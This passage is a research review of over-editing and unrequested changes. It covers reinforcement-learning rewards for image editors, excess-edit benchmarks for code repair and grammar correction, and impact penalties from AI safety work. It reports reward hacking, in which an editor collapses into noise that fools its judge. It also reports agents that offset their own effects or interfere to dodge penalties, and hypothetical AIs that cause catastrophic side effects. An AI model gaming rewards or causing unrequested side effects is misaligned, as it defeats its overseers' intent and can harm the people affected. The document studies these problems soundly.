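The ablations, in which Wu and colleagues left out parts of the method, show what each part contributed for Qwen-Image-Edit on GEdit-Bench.

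| Training | Editing score | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.56 | 19.5 |
| Judge's reward only | 7.74 | 18.2 |
| Judge and pixel rewards | 7.73 | 20.2 |
| The same, with the outside penalty | 7.69 | 22.6 |
| The same, with both penalties (full method) | 7.75 | 22.3 |
| Both penalties, no pixel reward | 7.73 | 21.1 |

The pixel reward added 1.9 decibels and the outside penalty another 2.5, so training the network on where the damage was helped more than scoring the whole background. The inside penalty, the last step to the full method, showed the trade-off again on a small scale, raising the editing score by 0.06 points but losing 0.3 decibels. On ImgEdit-Bench, the same step raised the editing score from 3.69 to 3.79, which makes the gain more believable.

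Wu and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on finished edits for the same 40,000 requests, with an added loss term for background similarity. PSNR rose to 20.3 decibels, but the editing score fell to 7.22. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because they had selected the requests for clear instructions and accurate masks, not for good finished edits.

### How ARRO counts errors

ARRO, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, uses no masks in training. The judge lists the errors in each attempt instead of grading it, and the reward depends on how many there are.

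The procedure has four steps. Suppose the editor has made 16 attempts at removing the sign from the street photograph.

1. **Listing.** A vision-language model compares each attempt with the source and writes two lists. One contains requested changes that are missing, such as "the pole is still there". The other contains changes that nobody requested, such as "the woman's nose is narrower".
2. **Merging.** A language model combines the lists from all 16 attempts into one checklist, or *rubric*, for each type of error. If one list mentions "warmer light" and another "the wall looks yellower", they can become a single entry. This step also deletes any change that the instruction requested or directly implied, so a missing shadow doesn't count as damage.
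3. **Checking.** The vision-language model goes back to each attempt and answers yes or no for every entry in the two rubrics. It can't add new ones.
4. **Counting.** Each attempt gets two rewards, which are minus the number of missing changes and minus the number of unintended ones.

Merging is necessary because a model may describe the warmer light once for one attempt and in three separate entries for another, giving equally good pictures different counts. When Chen and colleagues used the raw counts as rewards, the trained editor scored 3.28 on MinEval, their own benchmark, well below its base model's 4.72 and the full method's 5.67. These scores come from EditScore, a model judge that grades edits out of 10.

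The reward stage takes 33 model calls for a group of 16, which took 16 seconds on two data-center graphics processors.

### Why ARRO normalizes the two counts separately

To compare attempts within a group, training normalizes their rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The results are called *advantages*. A positive advantage makes similar outputs more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. With two rewards, training can either add them and normalize the total, or normalize each one and then add. ARRO normalizes each reward first, following *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

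The table shows four attempts at removing the sign. The last two columns use ARRO's weights of 0.3 for missing changes and 0.7 for unintended changes.

| Attempt | Missing | Unintended | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sign gone, much else altered | 0 | 6 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| B: sign still there, nearly a copy | 1 | 1 | +1.09 | +0.52 |
| C: sign gone, little else altered | 0 | 2 | +0.87 | +0.85 |
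| D: sign still there, much else altered | 1 | 7 | −1.26 | −1.12 |

When the program adds the rewards first, the near-copy B scores highest. Unintended changes range from 1 to 7 and missing changes only from 0 to 1, so unintended changes almost entirely determine the total. When the program normalizes first, it divides each count by its own spread. Removing the sign then affects the total in proportion to its assigned weight, and C scores highest. Finally, ARRO rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, which doesn't change their order.

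Adding the rewards before normalizing them can also hide how much better one attempt is. Liu and colleagues consider two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one attempt fails both and the other passes one, the normalized totals are −0.71 and 0.71, and they are the same if the other passes both. Normalizing each reward before adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so training reinforces the attempt that passed both more strongly.

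The experiments used language models. In five training runs per method, a small model learning to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with separate normalization and 30.2% without it. The model also produced the required format more often with separate normalization (80.7% versus 76.3%).

Normalizing each count separately can exaggerate small differences between attempts. If the judge finds one missing change in one of 16 attempts and none in the rest, that attempt's advantage on this count is −3.9, even if the judge was mistaken. Edit-R1 addresses the same problem by discarding groups in which nearly every attempt scored high and the scores barely differ. ARRO skips a group only if neither count varies at all.

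Normalization also doesn't prevent a model from optimizing whichever reward is easier. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly, but the models learned brevity first, and correctness suffered. Halving the weight on brevity made little difference. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better, raising accuracy on one set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, though more answers exceeded the length limit. Zhao and colleagues' gated product applies the same idea to editing, as does *WeLM-Image* (2026), an image model whose reward multiplies the other scores by the instruction-following score. ARRO has no gate, so a near-copy can still earn a positive advantage, as B does in the table.

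### ARRO's results and ablations

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Kontext on about 10,000 requests and tested it on four benchmarks. Its average EditScore rose from 5.21 to 5.88, and it improved on all four. On 600 examples with masks, the average pixel change outside the target fell by 8.4%. CoCoEdit's gain of 1.2 decibels on the same base model corresponds to a 13% smaller background error, but the comparison is rough because the two results use different pictures and formulas.

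Training with ARRO raised EditScore's grade for instruction following from 6.60 to 7.35 and left its separate grade for consistency practically unchanged, at 8.36 before and 8.31 after. The editor therefore carried out more of each request without doing more damage, as graded by EditScore, and pixel measurements showed slightly less damage. Of the 18 kinds of edit on one benchmark, moving objects improved the most, from 2.51 to 4.09. Removing objects got slightly worse, from 5.85 to 5.62, though each kind had only 50 requests.

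The ablations changed the reward and kept everything else the same.

| Reward | Average EditScore |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.21 |
| Both counts, normalized separately (ARRO) | 5.88 |
| Both counts, without merging the lists | 4.96 |
| Both counts, added before normalizing | 4.35 |
| Missing changes only | 4.09 |
| Unintended changes only | About 0 |
| EditScore's own grades for following and consistency | 3.78 |

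Penalizing only missing changes led to over-editing. When only unintended changes were penalized, the editor was producing pure noise after about 170 training steps, rather than copying the input, which would also have avoided the penalty. The judge found no unintended changes in the noise, although a person would say that everything in the photograph had changed. Judges are unreliable on images unlike those they normally grade, and reinforcement learning can drive an editor toward such images. When the reward penalizes both missing and unintended changes, noise no longer earns a high reward, because it lacks the requested change.

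Adding the rewards first gave a score of 4.35, which is lower than the untrained editor's, so in this experiment the order of two arithmetic steps determined whether training helped or hurt.

In the last row, an editor trained on EditScore's grades did worse on EditScore than one with no extra training. This result is harder to interpret because the EditScore project had earlier used its judge to improve a different editor. The settings may have suited ARRO's counts better than EditScore's grades. The editor also reduced pixel change outside the target by 6.8%, nearly as much as ARRO, while its overall score fell. Less background change is therefore weak evidence of better editing unless the editor still follows instructions as well as before.

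### How far to trust the gains

Both methods use rewards that resemble some of their tests. CoCoEdit is trained on PSNR and SSIM outside a mask, then tested on the same metrics outside masks made with much the same tools. Its training judge and test judge are two sizes of the same model. Wu and colleagues therefore also report LPIPS, which the reward didn't include. For Qwen-Image-Edit on GEdit-Bench, LPIPS distance fell from 0.185 to 0.162, so the pictures became more similar to their sources by this measure too. The human rankings are consistent with this, but most of the 30 volunteers were computer-vision researchers, and the volunteers saw the mask beside each set of outputs, which gave them a hint about where to look for damage that ordinary users don't get.

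ARRO's main test is less closely tied to its reward, although both rely on models from the Qwen3-VL family. Ten human evaluators preferred ARRO's edits in 61% of judgments and those of the editor trained on EditScore's grades in 23%. But the EditScore-trained editor scored below the untrained FLUX.1 Kontext, and the evaluators didn't compare ARRO with the untrained version, so we don't know whether they would prefer ARRO's edits to the original model's. They did compare trained and untrained versions of a second editor, OmniGen2, and preferred the ARRO-trained version in 54% of judgments and the original in 29%. The evaluators judged overall quality, so none of these figures measures preservation separately.

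Two other reviewers checked the rubrics and confirmed that 553 of 565 entries described something visible in the pictures, and that 58 of 60 groups had no obvious omission. They did not measure how often the judge assigned an entry to the wrong attempt, although the reward depends directly on those assignments. In a test on 20 simple computer-generated scenes with zero to three unintended changes, the largest pair of models counted the changes correctly 70% of the time and the smallest pair 40%. Counting them is probably harder in real photographs.

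CoCoEdit also has the weaknesses of masks. If a removed object's reflection falls outside the mask, the pixel reward and outside penalty favor leaving the reflection in place. Wu and colleagues also report that some clothing edits lose the fabric's pattern and folds inside the mask.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, and Wu and colleagues also report a single result for each version. CoCoEdit's 2.8-decibel gain for Qwen-Image-Edit is probably too large to be luck, especially since the other base model also improved. But the editing scores in CoCoEdit's ablations differ by only a few hundredths of a point, so a second run could easily rank the versions differently.

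## Editing code and prose

Scoring an edited photograph requires a mask or a model judge, and both are error-prone. Edited programs are easier to score. If a researcher breaks one line of a working program, restoring that line is the smallest sufficient repair, and the program's tests show whether a repair works. An unedited copy fails those tests, so it can't be mistaken for a careful edit. Prose has no such tests, but annotators can mark the changes that grammar requires.

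### Excess edit distance

Zhu and colleagues started with 400 Python functions averaging about ten lines. They broke each one with one or two small changes, such as swapping `<` for `<=` or shifting an index by one, and kept the broken version only if it failed its tests. In half of the functions, the repair changes a single *token* (one name, number or symbol).

To measure a repair, they count the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer version gives a distance $d$ between 0 and 1. If $C$ is the broken function, $G$ the correct original and $M$ the model's output, the *excess edit distance* is

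$$E=d(M,C)-d(G,C).$$

Suppose a broken function has 100 tokens, and its loop stops one item early because it uses `<` instead of `<=`. The correct repair replaces one token, so its distance is 0.01. A model fixes the operator but also adds 45 tokens of input checks. Its version has 145 tokens, 46 of them changed or added, so its distance is $46/145$, or 0.317, and its excess is 0.307. Restoring the original exactly would give an excess of 0. An untouched copy would get −0.01, slightly better than a perfect repair, so Zhu and colleagues average the excess only over repairs that pass the tests.

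The measure agrees well with human judgment. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and when a majority judged one repair more faithful to the original, that repair had the smaller excess in 97% of cases. But a large excess doesn't always mean over-editing. A reviewer checked 100 working repairs with high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary changes, while 17 were reasonable alternative fixes.

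GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix the one-line bug mentioned at the start. The added code validated the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the same input, and among those whose five attempts all passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60. The models that over-edited behaved as if they had been asked to write robust code. Across 530 heavily over-edited repairs by five models, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way instead of patching the existing solution.

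### Precision and recall for bug fixes

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) extends this approach to programs with several bugs. Its main set has 5,751 programs, each with one to four single-line bugs that language models inserted. *Precision* is the share of the lines a model changed that were necessary to fix the bugs, and *recall* is the share of bugs it fixed.

To check one bug, the benchmark takes the model's edits closest to it, applies the known fixes for all the other bugs, and runs the tests. Let $F_i$ be 1 if the tests pass for bug $i$ and 0 otherwise, $n_i$ the number of lines in the known fix, $N$ the number of lines the model changed, and $k$ the number of bugs. Then

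$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}F_i\,n_i,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}F_i.$$

A model that fixes two one-line bugs but changes ten lines has 100% recall and 20% precision. The published scores for this set are more lenient because they allow up to two extra lines per bug if the model's fix depends on them.

The last three scores in the table come from a separate test of 484 programs with bugs that span several lines, so they aren't comparable with the first five.

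| Model | Programs passing all tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| *Longer bugs:* Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
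| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex pass the tests about equally often, but GPT-5.1-Codex's precision is 32 points lower. Its recall is also lower than its pass rate, even though a program that passes every test should have no bugs left. The benchmark paper attributes most such cases to models restructuring the whole program, which prevents the evaluation from matching the new code to individual bugs. Precision on typical programs is probably higher than in the first five rows, because the benchmark left out 1,838 programs that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly.

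Models given up to three tries, with the test results after each one, fixed more bugs, but the precision of their edits stayed the same or fell. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision. Test results show whether a program works, but not whether the model changed more than it had to.

### Asking for a small repair

Zhu and colleagues asked each model to fix the function, with and without the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, adding the clause cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. The average pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, and 40 of the 50 combinations improved.

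GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.157, and its pass rate rose from 80.8% to 83.5%. Claude Opus 4.7's excess changed little, from 0.070 to 0.056, but the model already edited lightly and passed 92% of the tests.

Preserving more of the code probably raises the pass rate because every rewritten line is another chance to break something. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* provides some evidence for this. Among repairs that failed the tests despite some correct edits, 39% fixed every original bug but introduced a new one.

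All the scores in the table above came from prompts that asked for minimal edits. Without that request, precision fell sharply for every model tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points, and GPT-5.1-Codex ended up below 20%. A user who wants a small repair should therefore ask for one, though a very strict request can reduce correctness slightly. When Zhu and colleagues limited Qwen3-14B to changing three lines, its excess fell from 0.074 with the ordinary minimal-edit request to 0.024, but its pass rate also fell, from 80.3% to 79.3%.

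### Training on small repairs

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on about 4,100 broken programs. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a repair was

$$r=\begin{cases}0.1-E & \text{if it passes the tests}\\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

A perfect repair earns 0.1. The repair with 45 unnecessary tokens earns −0.207, slightly less than one that doesn't work. Any working repair with an excess above 0.3 ranks below a broken one. GPT-5.5's working repairs under the plain prompt have an average excess of 0.299, so a typical one would earn about the same as a failure. Most users would prefer a bloated working repair to a broken one, since they can at least run the bloated version.

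The odd ranking did no visible harm. A model rewarded only for passing the tests fixed 73.5% of programs with unfamiliar kinds of bugs, with an excess of 0.189. A model trained with the full reward fixed 78.2%, with an excess of 0.050. The full reward also avoids the collapse into copying seen in several image editors, because an unedited copy fails the tests and receives a reward of −0.2.

Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other methods: supervised training on the exact minimal repairs, supervised training on the smallest working repairs among the model's own attempts, and preference training, in which the model learned to favor its smallest working repair over its largest. The last column shows the score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

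| Training | Familiar bugs fixed | Unfamiliar bugs fixed | Excess on unfamiliar bugs | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, exact repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training on exact repairs apparently taught the model to reverse the kinds of damage in its examples. This didn't help with other kinds, and the model's general coding score fell by nearly half. The model did very little excess editing on unfamiliar bugs, but that measure covers only the minority of programs it repaired. Reinforcement learning fixed about as many unfamiliar bugs as the remaining two methods, with about half the excess editing. It also reduced the tokens changed per repair from 52 to 35 on real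 bugs in Java, a language absent from the training. The share of those bugs fixed stayed low, at 7.4% before training and 7.0% after.

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, multiplied a reward for small edits by a reward for working code, much like the gated product for images. They had found that models rewrite other models' code more than their own. Open-weight models did so in 14 of 16 comparisons, seven of them statistically significant. A stricter prompt did not reliably help Olmo3 7B, the model that made the largest edits. With that prompt, its edits were somewhat smaller on code from three of five models and larger on code from the other two.

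They therefore trained Olmo3 7B on changes from real software projects, with the reward

$$R=\frac{1}{1+0.33\,D_m/D_h}\times\left(0.2\,b+0.4\,p_{\text{old}}+0.4\,p_{\text{new}}\right).$$

The edit size $D$ is the number of changed characters plus one, multiplied by the number of changed lines plus one. $D_m$ is the size of the model's edit, and $D_h$ is the size of the human developer's edit. In the second factor, $b$ is 1 if the code builds, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the pass rate on tests that the source already passed, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the pass rate on tests that it failed. A fully correct edit scores 0.75 if it is the same size as the developer's and 0.23 if it is ten times that size.

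However, multiplying the two rewards doesn't reduce a copy's reward to zero. If the unedited function still builds, it earns 0.2 for building and 0.4 for passing the old tests. The first factor is close to 1, so the total reward is almost 0.6. A fully correct edit earns less than this once $D_m$ is a little over twice $D_h$. This effect is limited, since most unedited functions in the evaluation did not build, presumably because the code around them had changed.

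After training, Olmo3 7B's edits were less than half their former size on average. It passed all the tests more often on code by the four other models, for example 20.9% of the time instead of 12.4% on code by Claude Haiku 4.5, but its pass rate on its own code fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. The training also caused some under-editing. The model returned 20% of functions unchanged and often failed to carry a requested renaming through a function. But the training did more than encourage copying, because edits were also smaller on tasks that the model solved both before and after training.

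### Which parts of an agent's patch are necessary

Because nobody knows the smallest sufficient change for a real software project, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested whether each part of a finished patch was necessary. They collected 7,660 successful patches that 18 models made through GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, which can edit files and run commands and tests. They split each patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, reverted one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. If the tests failed, they counted the block as needed. A patch's *necessity* is the share of its code blocks that are needed.

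In one example, a function that reads dates should return nothing when given empty text, but it raises an error. The agent's patch has four blocks. One fixes the bug, and the others check the input's type, rename a variable and log a debugging message. The test fails only if the fix is reverted, so the patch has a necessity of one in four.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. Tests accounted for 61% of the extra edits and documentation for 13%. In code alone, the median model changed fewer lines than the developers, at 0.86 times as many. Necessity averaged 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers.

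Patch size alone is misleading because it counts a useful new test the same as a needless change to a working function. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the repaired programs, the agents' new tests caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

The necessity score can also mislead, because one needed line makes its whole block count as needed. A 60-line rewrite that fixes a one-line bug can therefore count as fully necessary, and a patch with a single code block scores 1 almost automatically. The agents' good results are thus consistent with the heavy rewriting that Zhu and colleagues found inside single functions.

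The comparison with developers also depends on how strict the check is. A project's tests don't cover every input, so removing a block can change the program's behavior without making a test fail. For each block that seemed unneeded based on the tests, Goel and colleagues had a model write inputs that exercised the changed code. They then ran the program with the block, without it, and with the developer's patch instead. If removing the block made the program behave less like the developer's version, they counted the block as needed. Average necessity rose to 0.970 for developers and 0.925 for agents, so the agents went from leading by 2.3 points to trailing by 4.5.

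This check favors developers because it uses their own patch as the standard. A developer's block counts as needed if removing it has any visible effect, but an agent's block must also bring the program closer to the developer's version. When any effect on behavior was enough for both, agents again scored higher, at 0.978 to 0.970. The results suggest that agents' code is about as necessary as developers' code, but they don't show that either is better. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks where most of the extra edits were in code, agents scored 0.797 and developers 0.785 on the original check.

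In SWE-bench Verified patches, 89% of the unneeded code blocks that Goel and colleagues examined changed how the program behaved, for instance by suppressing an error. They tried two ways to remove such blocks without the task's hidden tests. Models reviewing their own patches removed 36% of the unneeded blocks, and 66% of what they removed was unneeded. Reverting every block that the visible tests didn't require removed 67% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the blocks removed this way were needed, and 11% of the patches stopped working. It is therefore hard to trim a patch without removing part of the fix, even when the code can be run.

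### Code that should have gone

Agents can also leave too much of the old program in place. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared patches by five models with developers' changes for the same tasks. In 29% of the patches that passed the tests, the model kept code that the developer had removed, and bypassed it with a new condition or fallback. For instance, a developer deleted an obsolete assignment, while a model moved it under an `else`.

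A patch that keeps the faulty code and adds more code to avoid it both under-edits and over-edits. The median patch of this kind was 1.67 times the size of the developer's. The models edited the correct file for more than 92% of the lines that developers had deleted, but removed the exact line only about half the time.

Ordinary tests rarely detect when a model leaves old code in place, because they check what a program does, not which lines it contains. For 34 tasks with many deletions, Ebrahimi and colleagues added a check that fails if a particular piece of the old code remains. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 63.2% of attempts, but only 41.9% also passed the new check. Some of the rejected patches may be good alternatives, since a working guard is not always worse than a deletion, so the check doesn't measure how often leaving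 the code in place is a mistake.

Their benchmark CanItDelete removes this ambiguity. It has 200 tasks in which the model receives one file and a request to delete something, and the correct edit adds nothing. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded 79% of the time, and the worst 18%. About 70% of all failures left some of the unwanted code in place.

Telling models exactly which lines to delete raised the success rate of every model tested this way. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 97.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol improved only from 74% to 80.5%, because it still often deleted too much or added code. The share of tasks in which Qwen3-235B removed all the right code but also made other changes rose from 20.5% to 26%.

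Training had a similar effect in a small trial. Ebrahimi and colleagues added about 12,800 deletion examples to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, or 0.7% of the total. Incomplete deletions fell from 80.4% of CanItDelete tasks to 66.5%. About half of that drop came from correct edits, which raised the success rate from 6.5% to 13.7%. In the other half, the model removed the target but also changed something else. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved also rose from 25.4% to 30.7%, so learning to delete seems to help with ordinary repairs.

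### Correcting grammar without rewriting

Grammar correction has two separate tasks with explicitly different edit scopes. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes *minimal* correction as making only the changes needed to remove errors, and *fluency* correction as also making the text sound like a native speaker wrote it.

A minimal correction of "He go to school by the bus every days" is "He goes to school by bus every day", which takes three edits. "He takes the bus to school every day" is also correct and arguably more natural, but it replaces the student's phrasing. A teacher marking an essay usually wants the first version, so the student can see the errors.

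Scoring programs compare a model's edits with those of a human annotator. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's edits that match the annotator's, and recall $R$ is the share of the annotator's edits that the model made. Suppose the program divides the model's changes to the bus sentence into three edits: replacing "go" with "takes the bus", deleting "by the bus", and changing "days" to "day". Only the last matches an edit in the minimal correction, so precision and recall are both one third.

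The usual score for minimal correction combines the two as

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P+R}.$$

$F_{0.5}$ gives precision more weight than recall, so it penalizes needless changes more than missed errors. Suppose a text has ten errors. A cautious model makes six edits, five of them correct, for a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.50. An eager model makes 16 edits, nine of them correct, for a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.90. The cautious model has the higher $F_{0.5}$, 0.74 to 0.61, but if precision and recall had equal weight, the eager model would score higher, 0.69 to 0.63. A model that copies the text unchanged corrects no errors and scores 0.

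Language models tend to over-correct grammar. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 19.8% on web text with few errors, so about four in five of its edits didn't match the annotators' corrections. Some of those edits may have been acceptable, since a sentence often has more than one valid correction.

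*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested how far prompting can reduce over-correction. Asking Qwen3-8B for minimal edits, instead of just a corrected sentence, raised precision from 45.3% to 56.4% but lowered recall from 46.9% to 27.6%. The $F_{0.5}$ score, which gives precision more weight than recall, rose from 45.6 to 46.7. With equal weights, the score would have fallen from 46 to 37. Whether the prompt helped therefore depends on how much worse a needless change is than a missed error.

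Stronger models gain much more from careful prompting than weaker ones. With a prompt that Karpo and Chernodub refined over many rounds with an AI assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3 on a standard set of learners' essays, close to the 78.7 of the best single model trained for the task. The same prompt restrained Qwen3-8B so much that it made only 7% of the necessary corrections on a related set.

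The number of sentences in each request had a similar effect. Qwen3-8B left 44% of sentences unchanged when Karpo and Chernodub gave it one at a time, and 81% when they gave it 120 at once. Precision rose and recall fell for this model and for three much stronger ones. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that the model's attention is spread more thinly over a longer input, but they didn't test this explanation.

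Goto and colleagues had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that appeared in most of the attempts. The attempts tend to agree on grammatical corrections because an error usually has few possible fixes, while a sentence can be reworded in many ways. For Qwen3-8B on the same learners' essays, keeping edits that appeared at least seven times raised precision from 54.8% to 73.8% and lowered recall from 62.9% to 53.7%, which raised $F_{0.5}$ from 56.3 to 68.7. On a fluency dataset, where rewording is part of the task, the same model did best when every edit that appeared at least once was kept.

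The training data also affects how much a model corrects. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* cites experiments in which removing error-free sentences from the training data increased recall. Without those sentences, the training data has no examples where the right answer is to change nothing. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) first encourages over-correction to catch more errors, then removes the unnecessary changes. When general-purpose models such as GPT-4 Turbo did the second step, recall rose but precision fell.

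## Side effects and impact penalties in agents

Researchers who study agents were working on unrequested changes several years before anyone trained an image editor on written instructions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, it will probably hit the vase, because going around takes longer.

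The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues explain that a designer who rewards only one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. The agent may then cause major disruption to gain a tiny advantage in its task. They expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

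*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) applies the same reasoning to much more powerful systems. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could shut down the internet, and one with the goal of curing a person's cancer could kill her and destroy every cell in her body. Designers could add safety conditions one at a time, but the list would have to grow with the system's power. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose defining low impact in general and building that definition into the AI's goal.

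### Reward minus penalty

Most proposals have the same form. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, meaning a full description of the agent and its surroundings, and let $a_t$ be the action the agent takes. Its total reward is

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between those two states, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

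Penalizing irreversible changes is more flexible than banning them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent can cross a room without breaking a vase but has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban would prevent the agent from making the omelette. A suitably weighted penalty would be larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but smaller than the reward for the omelette.

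Suppose a robot can take a fast route with a reward of 1 and a deviation of 0.8, take a careful route with a reward of 0.9 and a deviation of 0.3, or do nothing, with a reward and deviation of 0.

| Penalty weight | Fast route | Careful route | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.92** | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0 |
| 4 | −2.20 | −0.30 | **0** |

The fast and careful routes tie when $1-0.8\lambda=0.9-0.3\lambda$, so $\lambda=0.2$. The careful route ties with doing nothing when $0.9-0.3\lambda=0$, so $\lambda=3$. The robot therefore takes the fast route when the weight $\lambda$ is below 0.2, takes the careful route when it is between 0.2 and 3, and does nothing when it is above 3.

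This example has a wide range of good weights because the careful route gives up so little reward. If that route earned only 0.3, the robot would never choose it. The robot would take the fast route up to a weight of 1.25 and do nothing above that. For the robot to choose a route with a deviation of 0.3 at some weight, the route has to earn more than 0.375, which is 0.3 times the fast route's reward per unit of deviation.

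Armstrong and Levinstein warn about this kind of jump. A cautious designer might start with a very large weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. In their example, a million small reductions leave the agent idle, and the next one takes it straight to dangerous behavior.

### Three baseline states

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It is easy to record, but it penalizes the agent for every later change, whatever the cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and the sushi isn't in its way. But eating the sushi can't be undone, so a penalty for departing from the starting state can lead the agent to take the dish off the belt. Preventing changes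 that the agent did not cause is called *interference*.

The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar baseline, the world in which the AI was never turned on.

Inaction is a poor baseline when the agent's job is to prevent something. In another of the grid worlds, a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent removes it, which earns a reward. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized at every later step for the vase being intact. It can avoid those penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting* because the agent undoes its own effects, in this case saving the vase.

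*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. Because this baseline is reset at every step, the agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

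Comparing single steps misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and when the vase falls a few steps later, it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The program therefore simulates two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing. In both, the agent does nothing from then on, and the penalty depends on how the two futures differ.

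### Measuring the deviation

Several deviation measures depend on *reachability*, which is how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs if it follows the plan $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. With a discount of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

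*Unreachability* is $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$, which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible change raises it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break 99 more with no further penalty. In a third grid world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it sideways, where it remains movable, or take a shorter route that permanently jams it in a corner. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push, so unreachability penalizes both equally and the agent takes the shorter route.

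*Relative reachability* instead asks how many states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline state. It averages the losses over all $n$ possible states $y$:

$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\left[R(s'_t;y)-R(s_t;y)\right]_+ .$$

The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as 0, so states that have become easier to reach don't cancel the losses.

An agent that jams the box in a corner can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so it receives a larger penalty than one that pushes the box sideways.

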